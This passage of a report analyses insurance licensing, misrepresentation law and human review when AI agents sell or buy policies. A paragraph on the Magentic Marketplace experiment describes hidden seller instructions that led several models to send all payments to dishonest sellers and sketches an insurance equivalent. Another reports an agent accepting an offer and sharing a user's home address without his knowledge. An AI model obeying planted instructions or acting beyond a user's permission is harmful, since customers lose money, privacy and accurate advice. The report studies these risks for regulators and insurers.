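The act also lets a commissioner suspend or revoke a firm's licence if its managers knew, or should have known, that an individual licensee had broken the rules, and nobody reported or corrected it. When an AI agent gives the bad advice, there may be no individual licensee. The commissioner could probably still rely on the act's general grounds, which cover any licensed producer, including a firm. But the firm could argue otherwise, and a state could remove that argument by adding a few words on software to the act.

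Licensing also lets regulators track people who move between employers. An insurer that ends its relationship with a producer must notify the commissioner within 30 days and say if it dismissed the producer for misconduct. The act does not require a notice when an insurer switches off an AI agent for misdescribing its policies, even though the supplier could then sell the same software to another insurer.

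The duty to name a responsible producer is optional and applies only in states that license firms as well as individuals. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Important Perspective for Insurance Agents* warned that if only "natural" persons need a licence, AI systems can do whatever their creators want. This warning is too strong for states that license firms, but it fairly describes what could go wrong in states that don't.

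### An AI agent run by an insurer or a producer

If a licensed insurance agency puts an AI agent on its website, the agency is the seller. Its licence covers the software when it explains a policy, recommends it and takes the order. The distinction between giving information and soliciting hardly matters here, since the agency may do both.

An insurance licence covers only particular types of insurance, such as property or life, and each state issues its own. Many states also require an insurer to appoint the producer as its agent. A human who sells only home insurance will usually say so when a customer asks about life cover, but a language model may start recommending life policies. The agency should restrict the subjects and states in which its AI agent can give advice, and shouldn't rely on the prompt alone to do this.

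When an insurer sells through its own AI agent, there may be no producer licence involved. Under the model act, people who sell insurance need a licence, but software can't hold one and the insurer itself doesn't need one. An insurer could therefore use software to replace 200 licensed call-centre staff, all of whom had passed an exam, without breaking the act's rules.

The state can still hold the insurer accountable through the insurer's own licence, and the insurer has far more to lose than a call-centre employee. Insurers' websites sold policies without a licensed producer well before AI agents did. But those websites mostly displayed wording that someone at the company had approved, whereas an AI agent answers questions such as "do I need flood cover?", which is the sort of advice the licensing exam was meant to cover.

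Selling through another company's chatbot makes it harder to say who gave the advice. *Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent* (Bolivar, 2026) describes Liberty Mutual as selling car and home insurance inside ChatGPT. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) describes only an app that gives car insurance quotes in seven states, which Liberty Mutual planned to extend to 40 by the end of the year. Recamara reports that Plymouth Rock's plugin binds coverage, while *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes* (Simpson, 2026) mentions only quotes. Both companies are insurers, so the model act wouldn't require either to hold a producer licence for this.

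Liberty Mutual says its own rating engine calculates the price, but the chatbot might add that the policy is the best one for a young family. Liberty Mutual wouldn't have written that recommendation, and another company owns the chatbot. Regulators have yet to test how an insurer meets its duties to customers on a platform it doesn't control, according to Insurance Business' *Liberty Mutual becomes first major US carrier to offer insurance quotes*.

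### One licensed firm behind many brands

Buddy says it holds insurance licences in all 50 states. A partner pastes eight lines of code into its website, and customers can then apply, get a quote, bind coverage and pay under the partner's brand. Buddy says its licences cover this checkout, which runs in a "producer controlled code environment". This presumably means a licensed producer, not the partner, controls the software that makes the sale.

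This arrangement is sensible as long as the partner stays out of the sale. If a bicycle shop adds the checkout to its website, Buddy's software collects the answers, proposes the contract and issues the policy, so Buddy needs a licence and says it has one. The shop only provides the page. But if the shop's own chatbot tells a customer to buy a particular insurer's theft policy, the shop is probably soliciting, and it can't rely on Buddy's licences.

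The shop can earn money from the arrangement without a licence, within limits. If someone lacks a required licence, the model act forbids paying them a commission for selling, soliciting or negotiating insurance. But *Activities Requiring Licensure*, a chapter of the NAIC's licensing handbook, gives the example of a trade association that receives a fee from an insurer for each member who buys a policy. The association needs no licence because it doesn't sell, solicit or negotiate. A fee for each sale still gives the shop a reason to push the insurance, so a regulator should want to see what its chatbot says.

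The claim that a producer controls the code is also weaker when insurance is sold through a chat, because a language model, not Buddy's engine, answers the customer's questions about coverage. If the partner or another company runs the model, Buddy controls the price but not the advice. Buddy's licences would be more reassuring if Buddy also controlled the model's instructions, tested its answers and kept records of the conversations.

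The model act doesn't limit how many brands one firm can sell through or how many sales one responsible producer can answer for. One named person could therefore be responsible for a million conversations without having read any of them.

### A chatbot whose owner has no licence

Four lawyers at Husch Blackwell used two prompts to ask a popular chatbot for advice on car insurance, in an experiment they call unscientific. Their article is undated, but the chatbot cited figures from August 2025, so they ran the experiment then or later.

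The first prompt was a question about what insurance a driver in Austin, Texas, should get. The driver worked from home and seldom drove their 2021 BMW X3 more than ten miles away. The chatbot gave average prices, recommended full coverage, named several insurers to get quotes from and suggested a comparison site. Husch Blackwell compares this answer to a consumer article in Forbes or on NerdWallet.

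The second prompt told the chatbot to act as the driver's personal insurance agent and said the driver would rely on its guidance. The chatbot accepted the role and recommended a named policy from a named insurer, with coverage levels and reasons. It estimated a premium of $75 to $110 a month, listed the steps to get a quote and offered to help with the form. As far as the lawyers knew, the company that ran the chatbot had no producer licence. They thought an objective reviewer could conclude that the chatbot was trying to sell one insurer's policy.

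The price estimate shows why competence matters. The chatbot first put the average premium in Austin at about $3,490 a year, or $291 a month. It then estimated that insuring a fairly new luxury car would cost roughly a quarter to two-fifths of that. Driving very little would lower the premium, but the estimate is not a safe basis for a customer's budget.

The chatbot didn't sell anything, since no contract changed hands. It probably didn't negotiate either, even though it discussed the terms of a particular policy, because its owner neither sold insurance nor obtained it for buyers. Whether it solicited is harder to decide, because it told a driver to get a quote for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company, which is close to urging the driver to apply.

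The agent's owner would reply that the driver asked for a recommendation and that answering a question isn't urging. Magazines name a "best insurer" every year without a licence. The drafters of the model act noted that lawyers, accountants and financial planners aren't soliciting when they give general insurance advice as part of other professional services. But a magazine's ranking isn't tailored to the car a reader drives, and the act's exemption for advertising covers printed publications and electronic mass media, not private conversations.

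State guidance helps a little. ResourcePro's *Rhode Island Bulletin 2026-1* summarises a state bulletin on pet insurance that treats marketing as providing information without urging anyone to apply for a specific product. The state bulletin lets licensed firms publish general material on what pet insurance covers and excludes. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *When you need a license* is stricter. It bars anyone without a licence from completing an application, proposing a contract, authorising a binder, or distributing information about coverage or rates that is not already public.

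Under rules like Washington's, the chatbot can give average prices if it found them on public websites. Helping with the quote form is riskier, and filling it in could require a licence. If an insurer paid the owner for each sale, the owner's claim that the chatbot only answered a question would be much less convincing, even though payment isn't part of the definition of soliciting.

### What regulators have done so far

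As of early December 2026, no state appears to have issued a bulletin or brought an enforcement action about the licensing of AI agents that bind coverage. There doesn't seem to be a bill on it either.

Texas has come closest to addressing this question. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (June 2026) includes agent licensing among the laws that apply when firms use AI. In Texas, only a licence holder may perform certain acts for an insurer, including taking an application, inspecting a risk and collecting a premium. The department also expects a person to "review and agree with all decisions" before a firm acts on a consequential decision made by AI.

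Read literally, that would rule out an AI agent that judges a risk and binds the policy by itself, if binding is a consequential decision. The department doesn't define "consequential decision" or mention binding, and it says it isn't trying to prescribe specific practices. It also doesn't say that the reviewer must hold a licence. An insurer planning to let an AI agent bind policies in Texas should ask the department first.

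The agenda in the NAIC's *Producer Licensing (D) Task Force Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for August covers criminal convictions, education, and forms for reporting dismissed producers, but not AI agents that sell insurance. In the minutes, the NAIC's *Producer Licensing (D) Task Force* (2026), Michelle Rafeld of the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud described criminals who use AI to impersonate licence applicants. She also said that organised groups get around the controls on online exams and finish them in under 15 minutes, so a human's licence isn't perfect evidence of competence either.

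At the NAIC's August meeting, insurers asked how to authenticate and authorise AI agents, according to the trade association NAMIC, but they were discussing complaints that customers make with AI. Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, was still urging the NAIC to pursue a model law on AI that month, Ross (2026) reports. The Florida Senate's *SB 202* would have required a qualified human to make decisions to deny claims, but it didn't cover sales. Its companion in the House failed in March, according to LegiList's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026).

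Pennsylvania has been cracking down on chatbots that pose as doctors, but White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, reported that chatbots on five websites still claimed to be licensed to practise medicine there. An insurance regulator could bring a similar case over a chatbot that claims to be a licensed agent, without having to decide what counts as soliciting.

### Who should have to qualify

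Some would leave the law as it is and hold the licensed firm responsible. A firm can pay fines and compensation, which software can't, and the risk of losing its licence gives it good reason to test its AI agent. This is probably enough for a $15-a-month renter's policy sold through a fixed rules engine. It works less well for advice, because the penalty comes only after customers have bought the wrong policies, and they may not find out until they make a claim. Holding the licensed firm responsible also does nothing about insurers that need no producer licence.

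Another option is to require the software to pass its own test. A useful test would simulate sales to customers who give vague answers, ask about exclusions or want something the firm can't sell. It would need many conversations to catch infrequent mistakes. If an AI agent misstates an exclusion in 1% of conversations, a test of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes, while a test of 500 has a chance of under 1%. The firm would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, which would be impractical if each of the 50 states ran its own. One shared test would be manageable, though firms might claim that the state had approved everything their software said.

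A cheaper option would be registration, in which a firm would tell the regulator which AI agents it uses to sell, who supplies them and which model they run on. Registration wouldn't make the agents competent, but if one started describing coverage that didn't exist, the regulator could find every other seller that used the same software. The NAIC may move in this direction. Lawson and colleagues expected it to produce a model law in 2026 on outside suppliers of data and models, and thought the law might include licensing. It isn't clear that such a law would cover software that talks to customers.

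States could adapt the model act's temporary licence into a trial licence for AI agents, with the firm as sponsor. Under the act, a commissioner can license someone without an exam for up to 180 days, restrict what they may do, and require a sponsor who "assumes responsibility for all acts" of the licensee. The provision is for people, such as the widow of an agent who needs to keep the business going.

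A stricter approach is to have a licensed person approve each sale of certain products. This makes most sense where mistakes are expensive and take a long time to emerge, such as when a customer replaces a life insurance policy. Each sale would then involve someone who has passed the exam and could lose their licence over it. But that person would have to read the conversation as well as the finished application. In the bakery's case, an application that said "panel replaced, May" would have looked fine. For cheap, standard policies, the cost of approval could exceed the profit on the sale.

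Without waiting for any of this, states could require an insurer that sells through an AI agent to name a licensed producer who is responsible for what the agent tells customers, as licensed firms already do in some states. This would work only if the producer could read the agent's conversations and switch it off.

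## When the customer also sends an AI agent

The bakery's owner answered the insurer's questions personally. A busier owner might tell a personal AI agent to find and buy a policy, so no person would take part in the sale. The contract would probably still be valid, since UETA covers deals between two electronic agents. But the insurer would be relying on a program that somebody else controls, and the owner might never see the questions or the exclusions.

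### AI agents that phone insurers

Customers' AI agents have started calling insurers. Liberate, whose own AI agents answer calls for insurers and insurance agencies, says calls from AI have roughly tripled. Its chief executive, Amrish Singh, said these calls were still few and came in spikes (Hinton, 2026, *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*). Most callers wanted quotes, and few asked for refunds or cancellations. Guardian Life's technology chief also said in October that AI agents were already calling insurers (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief*).

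Singh has a commercial interest in this claim, since Liberate launched a tool in September that flags AI callers. The starting number is also unknown, so readers can infer little about volume from the tripling. Still, the number could grow quickly, because an AI agent can phone every insurer in the country at almost no cost to the customer.

When a customer's AI agent calls one of Liberate's clients, a licensed human agent still handles the purchase. Liberate's software collects the details and transfers the call to the human, with a warning that the caller is an AI. The human checks the information and binds the policy. In *Thirty Seconds Of Your Voice Could Cancel Your Policy* (Hinton, 2026), Singh says that binding a policy on an AI's word carries a high risk of errors and omissions claims (claims against a firm for professional mistakes). He thinks the licensed agent should be able to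 demand to speak to a real person.

### Who sent the agent, and what it may do

Brokers and relatives have long called insurers for other people. Jamie Cuffe, whose company Pace sells AI agents to insurers, argues that insurers have to establish whom an AI caller represents and what that person has allowed it to do, just as they do with human callers. Cuffe says a policy number may help with identity but doesn't prove permission (Hinton, 2026, *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?*).

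A familiar voice is no longer strong proof of a caller's identity either. Singh described how a criminal could record 10 to 30 seconds of someone's speech, clone it, add a date of birth from public records, then call the insurer to cancel the policy and collect the refund. The criminal could make thousands of these calls at once. Detecting a synthetic voice doesn't solve the problem, because an honest customer's AI agent also uses one.

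A digital signature would be better evidence. The customer's device would sign a written permission with a secret key, and the insurer would check it with a matching public key. If anyone altered the permission, the check would fail. The insurer would also need a bank, a government or some other trusted body to have confirmed that the key belongs to the customer. Few AI agents sign anything so far. Hinton reports that the security company Arkose Labs found a verified signature in only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions. Singh says that businesses face 15 to 20 identity standards, because each developer of personal agents invents its own.

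The permission should also be specific. For example, the bakery owner might allow the agent to buy a business policy with at least $800,000 of property cover, for at most $5,000 a year, by the end of July. The permission should state whether the agent may accept terms and pay, or only collect quotes. The insurer's bind tool can check amounts and dates like these automatically.

An agent with broad permissions can act in ways its user doesn't expect. *AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Matt Robb let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer and gave out his home address, and a stranger arrived late at night. Meta told Robb that Muse could share the address because of permissions he had granted when he connected it to his profile.

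Suppose the bakery's owner asks the agent only for quotes, but it buys a policy anyway. The UN model law would probably treat the purchase as the owner's, unless the insurer should have known that the owner didn't expect it. In an American court, the insurer could try to rely on apparent authority, this time against the customer, by pointing to something the owner did, such as giving the agent a login and a company card.

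Insurers should probably demand more proof for a cancellation than for a purchase. A customer can usually cancel an unwanted policy and get most of the money back, but may discover only after a fire that their agent wrongly cancelled a policy. An agent that switches insurers both buys and cancels, so it should wait for the new policy number before cancelling the old policy.

If an owner withdraws a human agent's permission, the agent's actual authority ends, but an insurer that hasn't heard may still be able to hold the owner to a deal the agent makes. The same would probably be true of software. The owner therefore needs a way to tell the insurer, and the insurer should check for withdrawals at the moment of binding. If it checks only at 3:50 p.m., it will miss a withdrawal made at 4:05, before the software binds coverage at 4:10. Permissions that expire after a few hours would limit the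 harm from a missed withdrawal.

### What banks did, and what customers say they want

Banks faced the same problem in October 2026 and mostly kept outside AI agents out of customers' accounts. Citi doesn't let them log in or make transactions, though customers can still share read-only data (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase is keeping outside agents out until its own protective tools are ready.

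The banks have a financial motive as well as a safety one. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would pay $47 billion more a year if they had to offer 3% on deposits that now earn nothing, and AI agents could move that money to accounts that pay interest. Insurers have a similar conflict of interest, since many profit from customers who never shop around.

Customers who give an AI agent their password may have little protection. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) reports a person in the banking industry as saying that an agent's transactions can't count as unauthorised if the customer gave it the login. If insurers took the same view, a customer could be held to any purchase or cancellation the agent made.

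Among US consumers interested in agentic AI, 49% would let an assistant complete both routine purchases and larger ones that take research, according to PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*. The figure comes from a January 2026 PYMNTS Intelligence report based on 2,299 US adults. It has reached the insurance press and makes customers look fairly relaxed about using AI agents, but it isn't about insurance and excludes adults who weren't interested in agentic AI. If "interested" means the nearly 70% who were open to using an assistant for at least one routine task, a figure in PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy*, then the 49% amounts to about a third of all adults.

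Consumers seem more reluctant when asked other questions. In PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants*, a survey of 2,113 US adults, only about one in five said they would let an autonomous agent manage their finances or banking. A survey reported by Chain Store Age found that six in ten consumers wouldn't let AI spend any amount without approval. So a final "approve" button would probably suit most customers, and it would give the insurer better evidence of consent.

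### How a false answer gets into the application

An AI agent can have valid permission to act for a customer and still give the insurer wrong answers. Suppose the bakery's owner started frying doughnuts in February, and the insurer asks whether the business uses any cooking equipment that produces grease. The owner's AI agent might guess "no" because most bakeries only have ovens. It might copy the answer from last year's application, which lists only ovens. Or it might assume the question is about restaurants. In all three cases, the insurer would receive the same "no", stated with confidence.

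The need to supply complicated personal information has helped protect brokers from online competition, according to an argument quoted by the Casualty Actuarial Society, and AI could remove that obstacle. Using AI saves the owner an hour of paperwork, but the owner knows about the fryer, and the insurer would have learned about it from that paperwork.

An insurer could improve its forms by accepting "don't know" as an answer and requiring the agent to give a dated source for each fact. An answer such as "Ovens only, from an application dated July 2025" would prompt a follow-up question that a bare "no" wouldn't. The insurer could also send the completed answers directly to the owner for confirmation. Richardson and colleagues found that AI underwriters often decide without a necessary fact, and a customer's agent instructed to get a policy may have the same weakness.

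### When an insurer can rescind

American states differ on when a false answer lets an insurer avoid a policy, but they usually require the answer to be material, meaning that the truth would have affected the insurer's decision or its price. In many states an innocent mistake is enough. Massachusetts lets an insurer avoid a policy if the false statement increased the risk of loss, even without intent to deceive, and its statute covers statements made by the customer "or in his behalf". Texas has long required proof that the customer meant to deceive. A few states also consider whether the false fact contributed to the loss.

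Under the UK's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, consumers must take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything to the insurer, but they don't have to volunteer facts it never asked about. To decide whether a customer took reasonable care, a court considers how clear and specific the questions were and whether an agent was acting for the customer. The insurer has a remedy only if the customer failed to take reasonable care and the insurer shows that, without the misrepresentation, it would have refused the policy or offered different terms.

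| | Typical US state rules | UK 2012 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent and reasonable mistake | Rescission in many states if the fact was material | Insurer pays in full |
| Careless mistake | Rescission in many states, full payment in others | Remedy matches what the insurer would have done |
| Deliberate or reckless falsehood | Rescission if the fact was material | Insurer can refuse all claims and usually keep the premium |

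Responsibility for a false answer also depends on who filled in the form. If a customer tells the insurer's human agent the truth and the agent writes down something false, American courts often treat the insurer as knowing the truth and don't let it rescind the policy, unless the customer took part in the deception. If the customer's own broker makes the mistake, the customer is usually responsible for it. The UK Act similarly presumes that an intermediary acts for the consumer, with exceptions such as when the insurer has expressly authorised the intermediary to collect the answers on its behalf.

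A personal AI agent isn't a broker in law, but it belongs on the customer's side because the customer chose it and the insurer had no control over it. The insurer's AI agent belongs on the insurer's side. If the two agents talked to each other, the case may depend on the transcript. For example, if the customer's agent wrote "doughnuts fried on site" and the insurer's agent recorded "no grease", the insurer made the error. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep the transcript as well as the finished form.

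### The doughnut fryer

Suppose the owner's agent said "no" and the fryer causes a $300,000 fire. The insurer charged $4,200 but would have charged $5,600 if it had known about the fryer.

In a state with rules like Massachusetts's, the insurer has a good case for rescission, because a fryer increases the risk of fire. It would refund the $4,200 and pay nothing for the fire. In a state that requires intent to deceive, it would probably owe the full claim, since the owner never lied and software has no intention that the law recognises. If the fire had started in the electrical panel instead, the owner would also have a good defence in a state that requires the misstated fact to have contributed to the loss.

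The insurer's own conduct could change these results. A vague question about "commercial cooking" would weaken its case. A photograph of the fryer in the file would also weaken it, much as page six of the inspection report weakened its case over the electrical panel.

The 2012 Act wouldn't apply to a British bakery, because it covers only individuals who buy insurance mainly for purposes outside their business. The Insurance Act 2015 covers the bakery, and it requires a business to give the insurer a "fair presentation" of the risk, which can include facts that nobody asked about. But both Acts reduce a claim in proportion when an insurer would have charged more and the customer's mistake was neither deliberate nor reckless:

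Payment = claim × premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

With the same figures in pounds, the bakery would receive £300,000 × 4,200 ÷ 5,600, or £225,000. If the insurer would have refused any bakery with a fryer, it could refuse the claim and return the premium. If it would have required a fire suppression system, the court would treat the policy as containing that requirement.

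This fits AI mistakes much better than an all-or-nothing rule, because a customer who relies on a usually reliable agent is hardly a fraudster. A court could well call a customer reckless for telling the agent to enter whatever gets the lowest price. A customer who never looks at the agent's answers is probably careless, though less clearly so if the insurer invited AI agents and gave the customer no chance to review the answers.

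The 2015 Act also relies on human decision-makers, though its drafters probably didn't intend that to matter when software decides. For the purposes of fair presentation, an insurer "knows" a fact only if an individual who takes part in the decision to accept the risk knows it. Information in the insurer's files counts if it is readily available to such an individual. If software makes the decision, there may be no such individual, and the insurer could argue that it knew nothing in its own files. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, perhaps by treating whoever set the software's rules as the individual, but amending the Act would be safer.

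### Disclosures that only software reads

Before a sale, the insurer also sends information to the customer's agent. When Insurify blocked Muse, a spokesperson said a quote is "an offer of coverage, not just a price", according to Hemenway. Five weeks later, Insurify (2026) announced a gateway for AI agents. A gateway can ensure that the limits and exclusions reach the agent, but not that the agent passes them on to the customer.

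Courts generally hold people to terms they had a fair chance to read, even if they didn't read them, and most people don't read their policies. An exclusion for fryers without a suppression system would probably bind a owner even if only the owner's AI agent received the text. The owner might even be better informed than before, since an agent can read the whole policy in seconds and compare the exclusion with a receipt for the fryer, but only if the agent recognises the conflict and tells the owner.

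Some disclosures are meant instead to make a person stop and think, and the E-SIGN Act partly reflects this purpose. Where a law requires written information for a consumer, an electronic version is enough only if the consumer has agreed to receive it that way, in a manner that reasonably demonstrates that the consumer can open it. If an AI agent ticks the consent box, this shows only that the agent can open the information, not that the consumer can.

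Under E-SIGN, an electronic signature can be almost any sound, symbol or process, but a person must adopt it with the intent to sign. A customer who authorised an agent to buy a described policy arguably had that intent, but one who only asked for a price comparison didn't. Many states also require car insurers to get a written rejection from a customer who doesn't want uninsured motorist cover, which pays when the driver at fault has no insurance. If an AI agent rejects the cover to lower the price, a court could easily find that the customer never rejected it.

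Sending the customer a short summary before binding would solve most of this. The insurer could list the answers the customer's agent gave, the price and the main exclusions, and include a button to approve the purchase. This would slow the sale and lose some customers. For cheap policies, it might be enough to give the customer a few days to cancel for a full refund, as long as the insurer notifies the customer directly and not through the agent.

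Without such a step, customers may also lose UETA's protection against their own mistakes. That protection covers errors made by the individual, so it may not help when the customer's AI agent clicks the wrong box.

### How AI agents shop in experiments

Even an agent that answers and reports accurately may choose a poor policy. Bansal and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft tested AI buyers in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which 100 customer agents shopped for restaurant meals or home improvement work among 300 business agents. The customer agents had to search, ask questions, compare proposals and pay. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. A fast response gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer.

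If customers' AI agents behave the same way when buying insurance, an insurer that binds coverage in seconds will beat one that sends the application to an underwriter, even if the underwriter would have offered a better policy. A customer's agent could avoid this by waiting for a set number of quotes before comparing any of them.

The Microsoft team also had some sellers cheat by using fake awards, invented popularity, scare stories about rivals and instructions hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics. Hidden instructions led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest sellers. In insurance, the equivalent might be a policy description that includes an instruction for any AI reader to rank that policy first.

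The way a product is presented can affect whether an AI agent buys it, even when the seller is honest. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure the effect of each. All the models were more likely to choose products in the top row, but they differed in which columns they chose from most. They were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. When another AI made small changes to a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, the product sometimes gained substantial market share.

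Neither experiment tested insurance, and both used models that are now more than a year old, so the effects may differ in size for current insurance agents. Buying insurance could well be harder for an agent, because a customer may pay for years before discovering that the policy excludes the fryer, whereas a shopper soon finds out that a meal was bad. An agent that learns from its users' complaints would therefore get very little feedback on whether it had bought the right cover.

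## Whether human review is a real safeguard

If the bakery's owner and the insurer both use AI agents, an underwriter who checks the file may be the only person who can stop a bad policy before it starts. When insurers reassure Imsirovic of AM Best, they most consistently tell him that there is a human in the loop. The protection this gives depends on what that person sees and how long they have to review it.

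### What a reviewer sees and can change

The strictest arrangement is for an underwriter to approve every policy before it takes effect. The underwriter can refuse the application, change the terms or ask the customer a question. Nobody has relied on the policy yet, so mistakes are still easy to correct. But a busy reviewer will usually work from the agent's summary, which in the bakery's case would have repeated the mistaken note about the panel. The reviewer is much more likely to catch an error that is visible in the summary, such as accepting a bakery outside the insurer's territory, than one the agent made while writing it.

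Reviewing only exceptions gives the underwriter fewer files and more time for each. The AI agent, or a set of fixed rules around it, refers unusual cases, and the agent binds the rest. The underwriter keeps the same powers, but only over the referred cases. In Richardson and colleagues' tests, the best system decided 20 applications without a crucial fact, and an underwriter who saw only referrals would have missed all of them. Fixed rules, such as referring any building over 50 years old, don't depend on the agent flagging its own uncertainty, but someone has to think of them in advance.

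Sampling takes place after the policy has started. A reviewer rereads complete files, including the original documents and the agent's log. Reading 50 files in a six-hour working day leaves about seven minutes for each. If the agent binds 2,000 policies a day, 97.5% of them go unread. Sampling can therefore measure the error rate well, but it is unlikely to catch any particular bad policy. When the reviewer does find one, they can have the agent's instructions corrected and the policy cancelled with notice, but they can't reverse a loss, such as a fire, that has already happened. Sampling also depends on the log, and Li, an actuarial consultant at the insurer Amerisure, describes two incidents involving an AI agent called OpenClaw in which it was hard to reconstruct what the agent did and why.

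Under live monitoring, also called human on the loop, a person watches totals and alarms while the agent works and can pause it. At 2,000 policies a day around the clock, the agent binds one about every 43 seconds, so a person who takes ten minutes to react lets through about 14 more policies. Like an automatic stop, monitoring can catch a burst of $4.20 policies but not a single ordinary-looking sale such as the bakery's.

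### 10.8 seconds for each decision

Suppose one underwriter has to approve all 2,000 decisions in six working hours. That leaves 10.8 seconds for each decision, which is long enough to read a name, an address and a premium, but not a nine-page inspection report.

| Time spent on each file | Files per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed for 2,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 seconds | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 360 | 6 |
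| 5 minutes | 72 | 28 |
| 20 minutes | 18 | 112 |

Hiring 112 underwriters may be reasonable when the cost is spread across policies. If an underwriter costs the insurer $400 a day, a 20-minute review costs about $22 and a five-minute review about $5.60. The longer review would have cost about half a percent of the bakery's $4,200 premium. On a renter's policy at $15 a month, even the five-minute review would cost about 3% of the year's premium, which could be a large part of the profit.

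Reviewing only exceptions gives an underwriter much more time for each file. If the agent refers 5% of its 2,000 daily cases, one underwriter has 100 files a day and 3.6 minutes for each. The insurer then has to trust the agent's other 1,900 decisions.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

More time helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's answer even when other information contradicts it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very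 experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Those numbers are alarming because the radiologists were specialists doing a task from their own job. But other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and introduced one in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, reported automation bias below 10% in both groups.

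The results may differ partly because the tumour experts gave an answer before seeing the AI's, while the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion as they decided. An insurer could ask its underwriters to check a few important facts, such as the state of the electrical panel, before showing them the AI agent's conclusion.

*What is Human in Judgment?* also measured only whether people accepted wrong advice, not whether they would overlook a problem the machine never mentioned. An underwriter would be in the second situation if the agent's summary left out the panel.

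Reviewers are also influenced by how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. In underwriting software, approving a policy may take one click while refusing it requires a written explanation. An insurer could easily make both choices take the same effort.

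Some of the evidence on automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while several of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Underwriters are experts with a stake in the result, so the four studies may be a better guide, though the radiologists who showed the bias were experts too. Wrong advice also reduced accuracy in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a person.

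There seems to be no comparable experiment on insurance underwriters. An insurer can test its own review by slipping files with known errors into the queue and counting how many its underwriters stop. If the agent wrongly accepts 1% of 2,000 daily applications and reviewers catch half of those errors, 10 bad policies still get through each day, compared with 20 without review.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

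The best-known case of nominal human review comes from health insurance claims. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system that the insurer Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. Software compared each claim with Cigna's list of the diagnoses that justify certain tests and treatments. Cigna paid the claims that matched. The software marked the rest for denial, and a company doctor signed off on the denials in batches.

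Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with about 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 every working day.

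Cigna used PxDx because proper review cost too much. According to former executives, processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. PxDx made it cheap to refuse them. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

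Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of the denials, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision, partly because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an independent reviewer found the test justified, seven months after he had it.

Cigna says the reporting was full of errors. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and leads to denials of less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. Cigna also says that the system simply matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI, that patients have already had the treatment, and that their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. The company says its medical directors review the claims that don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told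 ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that their health plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and that California law required a licensed physician to make denials on that basis. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) barred three of the six plaintiffs from pursuing their complaints about Cigna's PxDx system, because Cigna's evidence showed that their claims had never gone through it. Other plaintiffs' complaints about the system survived. As Courthouse News explained, a judge at that stage decides only whether the complaint is plausible, so the ruling isn't a finding against Cigna.

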